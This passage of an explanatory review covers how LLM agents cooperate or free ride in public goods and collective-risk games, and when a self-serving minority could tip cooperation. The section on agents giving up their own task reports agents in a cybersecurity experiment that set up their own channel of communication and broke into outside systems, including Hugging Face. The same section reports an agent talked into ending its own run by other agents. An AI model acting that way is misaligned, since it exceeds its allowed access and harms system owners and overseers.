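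Changing how the models are trained or prompted can also reduce the decline. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model whose cooperation had declined in all four games, on explanations that took future rounds into account. When the model was given 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, even in games it had not seen in training. Asking agents to choose without writing out their reasoning also often reduced the decline.

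### Cooperation over many rounds

Some agents settle into lasting cooperation, although they may need a lot of help. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent's share depends on its bid relative to the others' bids, so they all save money by bidding less together, but each has an incentive to bid more.

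Agents prompted to care only about the current round ended up at the selfish equilibrium. When prompted to maximise their total over several rounds, they changed their bids only slowly, and the result depended on where they started. They cooperated when the prompt also explained that everyone would gain from lower bids, suggested signalling with a low bid, and told them to match low bids and punish exploitation. In two-agent games with this prompt, they approached the best joint outcome.

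Yao and colleagues fitted an equation to the agents' choices, with one term for the weight an agent puts on the other players' payoffs. This weight fell to near zero as soon as an opponent broke the cooperative pattern, rather than gradually. The drop is much sharper than in the average table from Zurich, and a population of such agents could have a tipping threshold. But the prompt in the bidding game told agents to punish exploitation, and the researchers built the equation from the agents' own explanations, so the sharp drop may partly reflect the instructions.

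Cooperation also depended on what the agents could observe. In groups of more than two, they cooperated when they could see each other's individual actions, but did not get close to the best outcome when they could see only the total. In their explanations, the agents wrote that they could not estimate the joint payoff without knowing how many others there were. Seeing individual actions may therefore help agents begin to cooperate, even though it also makes a defector easier to notice.

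### How much depends on the instructions

GPT-4o behaved very differently in the two main comparisons. It contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's single-round games, where the prompt set no goal. When Tewolde and colleagues told it to maximise its own points and to reason before choosing, it free rode in about 80% of its choices. The two games had different group sizes but the same MPCR. This evidence doesn't support calling GPT-4o a cooperator or a free rider without specifying its instructions.

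This matters for AI delegates because a principal's instructions help determine how the delegate behaves. The share of self-serving agents in a population therefore depends on what people ask for as well as on which models they use.

An instruction to cooperate doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a test in which eight models were told to maximise their group's total revenue, and an agent lost nothing by helping another. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the exchange to separate failures to cooperate from failures to do the task, and found that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Other agents in the group would see such a model as a defector, even if its principal had intended it to cooperate.

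Even small changes in wording can affect how much models contribute. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds in which each could contribute up to 10 points a round. They told some models that their opponent was "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. This changed average contributions by as much as 4.2 points.

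The direction of the change depended on the rest of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 gave more when told it was playing with itself if the prompt also told it to be selfish. When both models were instructed to put the common good first, all four models in the study gave less if told they were playing with themselves. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons, the largest change was 1.3 points. Any forecast that relies on agents recognising their own kind would need to hold under similar changes to the prompts.

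The models' training data probably also includes writing about these games. Li and Shirado did not tell the agents in advance that the game would repeat, partly because the models might have learned from the literature that cooperation is beneficial in repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their agents did best in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because it appears so often in training data. An agent that cooperates because it recognises a textbook problem might not cooperate when the same conflict of interest arises in a negotiation over computing time.

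However, familiarity with the games can't explain everything. According to the same literature, free riding is the selfish player's best choice, and models with similar knowledge behaved very differently. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story and changed some of the payoffs, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. They tested only two models this way, but the two had been at opposite ends of the original results.

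In all these games, the agents play for points that buy nothing. Experimenters can pay people more and see whether their behaviour changes. An agent has no use for money, so the equivalent test would give it a real task whose success depends on how much it keeps for itself. Games played for points can't show whether an agent would treat its principal's budget as it treats the points.

### Agents that gave up their own task

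In a recent incident with stakes closer to real ones, agents cooperated instead of free riding. i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) describes a cybersecurity experiment in which each agent had its own task and separate digital environment. The agents found ways to communicate, set up an improvised message board and divided the work. Some broke into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get information that could help with their tasks.

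METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, documented several cases in which agents gave up their own chance of success for the group. One agent at first questioned whether it was worth sacrificing its remaining running time, but after other agents repeatedly encouraged it, it carried out an experiment that would effectively end its run.

The sociologist Or Rubin, of Tel Aviv University, offers three explanations as hypotheses. Training may have made the agents so agreeable that they give in to pressure. They may have picked up self-sacrifice from human writing. Or their developer may have trained them in teams and rewarded them for the group's result.

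The explanations imply different behaviour in mixed populations. Team training would make agents generous towards partners that share their goal, but not obviously towards agents acting for rival companies. Agreeableness would make them generous towards anyone who asks. An agent that gives in to repeated requests would be easy for a self-serving agent to exploit, but it might also keep cooperating after a conditional cooperator had stopped.

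The agent in METR's example changed its mind because others argued with it, a kind of influence that most of the games leave out. In the public goods experiments with language models, agents learned about each other only from past choices. We can't tell from METR's cases how often agents resisted such arguments, because METR selected cases in which something unusual had happened.

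## Would a minority of self-serving AI agents tip a cooperative population?

In the experiments with language models, some agents kept contributing whatever the others did, while others cut back when their partners defected. How common each kind is matters for the argument that a few self-serving agents could ruin cooperation among the rest:

1. Some principals deploy self-serving agents, which get more for them at other people's expense.
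2. The cooperative agents achieve less for their own principals as a result.
3. These agents cooperate less, or their principals replace them or give them new instructions.
4. Cooperation falls further, which gives the remaining cooperators a reason to do the same.

The third step combines a fast feedback loop with a slow one. Agents can cooperate less during an interaction because of what they have just seen, possibly within seconds and without any person noticing. Principals may take weeks or months to compare results and decide they want a less generous agent. Public goods experiments are direct evidence only about the fast loop, because players respond to each other during the game and nobody replaces them with someone more selfish.

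### A busy service

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with limited capacity. If too many send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous and can't negotiate with each other.

Suppose that cooperating means sending fewer requests when the service is busy. At first, every agent shows full restraint. Then 20% of the principals switch to self-serving agents that never slow down. The other agents are unconditional cooperators and matchers. Matchers show as much restraint as the average agent did in the last round. The table applies the earlier formula for matchers and unconditional cooperators to two such populations.

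| Average restraint | 50% unconditional, 30% matchers | 10% unconditional, 70% matchers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 100% | 100% |
| Round 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Round 2 | 74% | 66% |
| Round 3 | 72% | 56% |
| Round 10 | 71% | 35% |
| Settles at | 71% | 33% |

The self-serving agents directly remove 20 percentage points of restraint in both populations. The matchers' reaction removes another 9 points in the first and 47 in the second. The mix of the other agents can even matter more than the number of defectors. Restraint settles at 56% with 50% unconditional cooperators and 40% defectors, but at 50% with only 10% of each.

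Neither population has a tipping threshold. A sudden collapse would require agents that stop cooperating abruptly or a service that fails abruptly.

### How agents respond within a game

Willis and colleagues found something close to a threshold in groups of up to 256 agents. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for a 20-round public goods game and turn them into code. Some prompts asked for a strategy that served the group ("Collective") and others for one that served the agent itself ("Selfish"). The researchers then mixed the two kinds in different proportions, with each group using strategies from a single model. Agents saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

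With Claude's and GPT's strategies, welfare collapsed only once about 60% of the agents were Selfish and 40% Collective. Both models' Collective strategies were fairly close to a rule of cooperating if at least one of three other players had just cooperated, which tolerates a lot of defection.

Gemini's groups sustained cooperation best, even though its Collective strategies were closer to a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had, which should make them fragile. The groups held up because even Gemini's Selfish strategies often cooperated until the last round. An agent whose principal tells it to be selfish therefore doesn't always free-ride, and the share of self-serving agents may overstate the share of defectors.

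A single agent can do much more damage when the group has to reach a fixed target. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents play a collective-risk dilemma. Each agent started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, every agent risked losing whatever it had left.

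Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always gave 2 units each per round and reached the target in every game. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically gave 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group 2 units short. The other agents had no later round in which to respond, so this was not unraveling. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 did better after the same substitution because they contributed slightly more than necessary. Spare capacity would protect a shared service in a similar way.

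Most of the models responded only partly to free riders. When playing with copies of themselves, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 20 units each over the game. With five scripted partners that gave nothing, Claude and GPT still gave about 8 and Gemini about 14, while Qwen gave 30. If agents give this much when everyone else defects, a 20% minority of defectors may not make them cut back much. However, the prompt described the pool as a "climate account" and said the group must reach the target, so agents may cut back more in response to free riders in an ordinary business setting.

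### When principals choose again

The slow loop can spread self-serving behaviour even if no agent changes its strategy during an interaction. Suppose that each additional percentage point of self-serving agents eventually leads the principals of another *h* percentage points to switch. If *h* stays constant and below 1, then

final share = initial share / (1 − *h*).

An initial self-serving share of 20% grows to 40% if *h* is 0.5, and to the whole population if *h* is 0.8. In the first busy-service population, growth from 20% to 40% would lower restraint from 71% to 43% if all the new self-serving agents replaced unconditional cooperators.

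Willis and colleagues simulated the slow loop with 512 users who sometimes copied another user's model and attitude, more often when that user had earned more. In the public goods game with groups of 64, 11% of users ended up with Collective agents, and welfare fell to 4% of the possible gain. In groups of four, 40% had Collective agents and welfare was 65%. Since welfare in this game equals the share of cooperative choices, the Selfish agents in the small groups must have cooperated more than 40% of the time.

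Willis and colleagues attribute the better result in small groups partly to chance. Some small groups contain only cooperative agents, and their high earnings make other users want to copy them. But the temptation to defect was also stronger in large groups. The experimenters doubled the pot in both sizes, so the MPCR was 0.5 in groups of four and 0.03 in groups of 64. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the collapse came from group size.

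Huynh and colleagues varied the size of the whole population while keeping groups at six agents. When the population was a single group, imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed less than its partners. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. An agent that gives less than others in its group always does better than they do, but groups that fail earn less than groups that succeed. The slow loop should therefore be weaker if principals compare results across many separate groups than if they look only at competitors using the same service.

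Both simulations assume that principals copy whatever earns more. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and describe where such a population would end up but not how quickly it would get there.

### How people reprogram their delegates

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports how people changed their agents after a bad result. In the experiment, 460 people played a collective-risk dilemma in groups of four. Some chose their own contributions each round. Others filled in a table that set how a simple software agent would respond to the other players, and couldn't change it during the game.

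Of the 284 people who used agents, 252 made the agent's starting strategy depend on what the others did. This suggests that many people may want conditional agents, although a conditional strategy can also mean giving more when others give less.

The groups then played a surprise second game. Before it began, people with agents could see how their groupmates had programmed their agents and could reprogram their own. Those whose group had missed the target raised their contributions a lot, which is the opposite of what the slow loop predicts. Terrucha and colleagues think these people treated the failure as a mistake to correct instead of a betrayal. Among groups without agents, those that had failed gave less in the second game than those that had succeeded, but only seven groups had failed.

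This is encouraging, but the target gave people a reason to contribute more, because a small increase could save everyone's money. In an ordinary public goods game, a principal whose agent has met free riders gains nothing by making the agent more generous unless the others contribute more in response.

### Suspicion before anyone defects

People may cooperate less even before they meet a self-serving agent. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), 161 people in the two main conditions played the standard public goods game once, without using AI themselves. Those who knew that some groupmates might consult AI gave 7.39 tokens on average, 22% less than the 9.53 given when nobody was allowed to use it. The evidence is modest, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.042.

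The share of conditional cooperators did not change significantly (80% when others might use AI and 73% when they couldn't), but people raised their own contributions less as others gave more when AI was allowed. By the formula for matchers, this would lower the level at which giving settles even with the same number of defectors.

Fear of free riders probably explains only a small part of the effect. When AI was allowed, people expected others to give 0.5 fewer tokens, a statistically insignificant difference, but gave 2.1 fewer themselves. They also felt less close to groupmates who might use AI and thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate. If principals react the same way, they might tell their delegates to be less generous from the start.

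Suspicion may matter less once people see what others do. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, grouped three people with a bot for ten rounds and described the bot to them as either a person or an AI. Contributions were nearly the same under both descriptions, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than about 4 tokens out of 100.

The bot's behaviour also had surprisingly little effect on contributions. It gave all 100 tokens every round in some groups and nothing in others, which changed the average contribution of a player's groupmates by 33 tokens. Under the belief and contribution rules from Zurich, people with the generous bot should have given about 11 tokens more in round two than people with the bot that gave nothing, but contributions in the two conditions largely overlapped. People saw only the group total, so they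 couldn't identify the free rider, though they could have worked out the average. The experiment had only about 27 groups for each kind of bot and may have missed a moderate effect, but the result makes it seem less likely that one hidden free rider in a group of four would cause a rapid collapse.

### Agents that cooperate unconditionally

Unconditional cooperators, who give a lot whatever others do, are rare among people, but a developer can deploy as many such agents as it has customers for. In the busy-service example, turning 40% of the population from matchers into unconditional cooperators raises restraint from 33% to 71%.

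These agents are easy to exploit. Sydney Smith found that people in a public goods game tended to free ride on generous players, which often meant free riding on ChatGPT. AI agents can free ride too. In Huynh's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributed far more than the group needed. Unconditional cooperation therefore weakens the fast loop, but it may strengthen the slow one because principals see other people's agents taking advantage of theirs.

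Agents that reciprocate might avoid some of this. *AI Agents That Mirror Human Behavior Can Shift Groups Toward Cooperation* (2026) describes a Michigan State University study in which agents that reciprocated, instead of cooperating unconditionally, moved groups towards cooperation. But reciprocal agents, unlike unconditional cooperators, can also pass on a decline in cooperation. A population with both unconditional and reciprocal cooperators could keep cooperation from collapsing while giving other agents some reason to cooperate.

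### Many agents running on one model

People usually decide separately whether to cooperate, but a developer can change the behaviour of thousands or millions of AI agents at once. For example, a carmaker could program its self-driving cars to let others merge, or to favour cars of the same brand (Hintze, 2024).

If a population is close to a threshold, one such decision could push it over. In the earlier example of cooperators who quit once they see too many defectors, 10% committed defectors did little harm, but 13% led to collapse. A provider with 3% of the market could add those three percentage points with a single update.

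Different models can also respond very differently to the same request. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each what to contribute in the one-shot public goods game. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing in 95 of its answers, and Gemini 3 Fast did so in 43. If people switched chatbots, their contributions could therefore change even if their own attitudes stayed the same.

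Shared models can also protect cooperation. A developer can reverse a bad update in every agent, but has no such way to restore the expectations of disappointed people. If the agents have similar tolerances for defection, it also takes more defectors to start a collapse, but once there are enough, nearly all the agents stop cooperating at about the same time. It isn't clear how similar agents on one model would be, since Willis and colleagues got widely varying Collective strategies from each of their three models.

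### Telling defectors apart

Agents that can identify defectors don't have to respond by cooperating less with everyone. If the matchers in the busy-service example ignored the self-serving agents and matched only the others, they would keep showing full restraint, and the average would stay at 80%. If the service also excluded the self-serving agents, the average among the remaining agents could return to 100%.

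Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, show with a mathematical model how much a selective response can help. Their players live in a network, interact with their neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. The researchers add agents that cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. For cooperation to be favoured in the long run, the share of these agents has to exceed

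[(*c*/*b*) × *k* − 1] / (*k* − 1),

where *c* is the cost of cooperating, *b* is the benefit to the other player and *k* is the number of neighbours each player has. With four neighbours and a cost equal to half the benefit, the result is 33%. Agents that have no direct effect on anyone's earnings can also help, by separating cooperators from defectors, but then 67% of the network has to consist of them.

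In the main simulations, cooperation among the ordinary players was highest when agents made up 40 to 50% of the network. Above that share, the agents separated cooperators from each other and made it harder for cooperation to spread. The ordinary players were simulated, so the results don't show how people would respond to such agents.

A selective response also requires reliable information. A self-serving principal could spread its requests over several accounts or claim that every task is urgent. An honest agent with an unusually busy user might look like a defector. Tewolde's experiments showed that agents can misuse even accurate records.

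Mistakes of this kind could lower cooperation without any defectors. If a population has 10% unconditional cooperators and 90% matchers who always underestimate the average restraint by a tenth, restraint settles at 53% instead of 100%. If half the population cooperates unconditionally, the same mistake lowers restraint only to 91%.

### Seconds instead of rounds

If the agents in the busy-service example update every ten seconds, the population with 70% matchers falls from full restraint to 35% in under two minutes. After the defectors leave, the population takes about five rounds to regain half of the lost restraint, compared with two rounds to lose half of it.

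*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading. Autonomous agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people will often be too slow to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safeguards before the agents start interacting.

Speed can also help a cooperative population. Agents that meet often have more chances to learn who defects and more future interactions at stake. Developers can also inspect and test an agent's strategy in advance if it is a fixed program, like those in Willis's experiment. A live language model is harder to check because its behaviour may depend on details of its history and instructions.

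### Sanctions from platforms and law

The operator of a service can slow down or block an account directly, which avoids the burden and revenge that limit punishment by peers. Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) points out that among AI agents, who bears the burden of punishing depends on how people design the agents.

A penalty deters a self-serving principal only if the expected loss is larger than the gain. An operator that detects one violation in 20 needs a penalty worth more than 20 times what a violation earns. Blocking an account may be enough if the principal depends on the service, but not if opening another account is free.

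Tomašev and colleagues propose several rules that would make defection easier to detect or less profitable. Agents could carry credentials, register with the markets they use and build reputations, and operators could monitor their interactions. They also suggest giving every user the same budget of a virtual currency, which their agents could use to bid for computing power or priority. In the busy-service example, an agent that treated every request as urgent would soon run out of currency, so restraint would depend less on goodwill. But more capable agents might bid more skilfully, and people without agents could be left out.

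These rules need someone with authority over the shared resource. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that took some small code-hosting sites offline while competing to download training data. Site owners can block crawlers, but many have limited means of identifying the crawlers' operators. Cooperation among agents can also harm outsiders, for example if sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, so a platform can't treat all cooperation as good.

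### Measuring a real threshold

A service's repeated failure is poor evidence that a self-serving minority made cooperation collapse. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Researchers would need further measurements to estimate how many defectors a particular population can tolerate.

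| Quantity | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Share of activity that comes from self-serving agents | A single agent that sends a million requests can do more harm than many small ones |
| Share of agents that cooperate unconditionally | They limit how far the fast loop can go |
| How steeply the other agents respond, and how widely their tolerances vary | This determines whether cooperation declines gradually or collapses |
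| What agents can observe, and how often they mistake honest use for defection | Hidden defection and false alarms change how agents respond |
| How many principals switch after seeing self-serving agents do better, and how quickly | This is the strength of the slow loop, *h* in the formula |
| Share of agents that run on each model | It shows how many agents one update could change |
| How much load the service can take before it fails | A service without spare capacity can fail because of one agent |
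| Chance of detection and size of the penalty | They determine whether self-serving behaviour pays |

Researchers can measure how agents respond by giving the same agent different histories, much as the strategy method does with people. The switching rate is harder to measure because it depends on what principals notice, how they explain a bad result and whether a better agent is available. It may also rise as self-serving agents become more common. If so, the slow loop could have a threshold even if every agent responds gradually.
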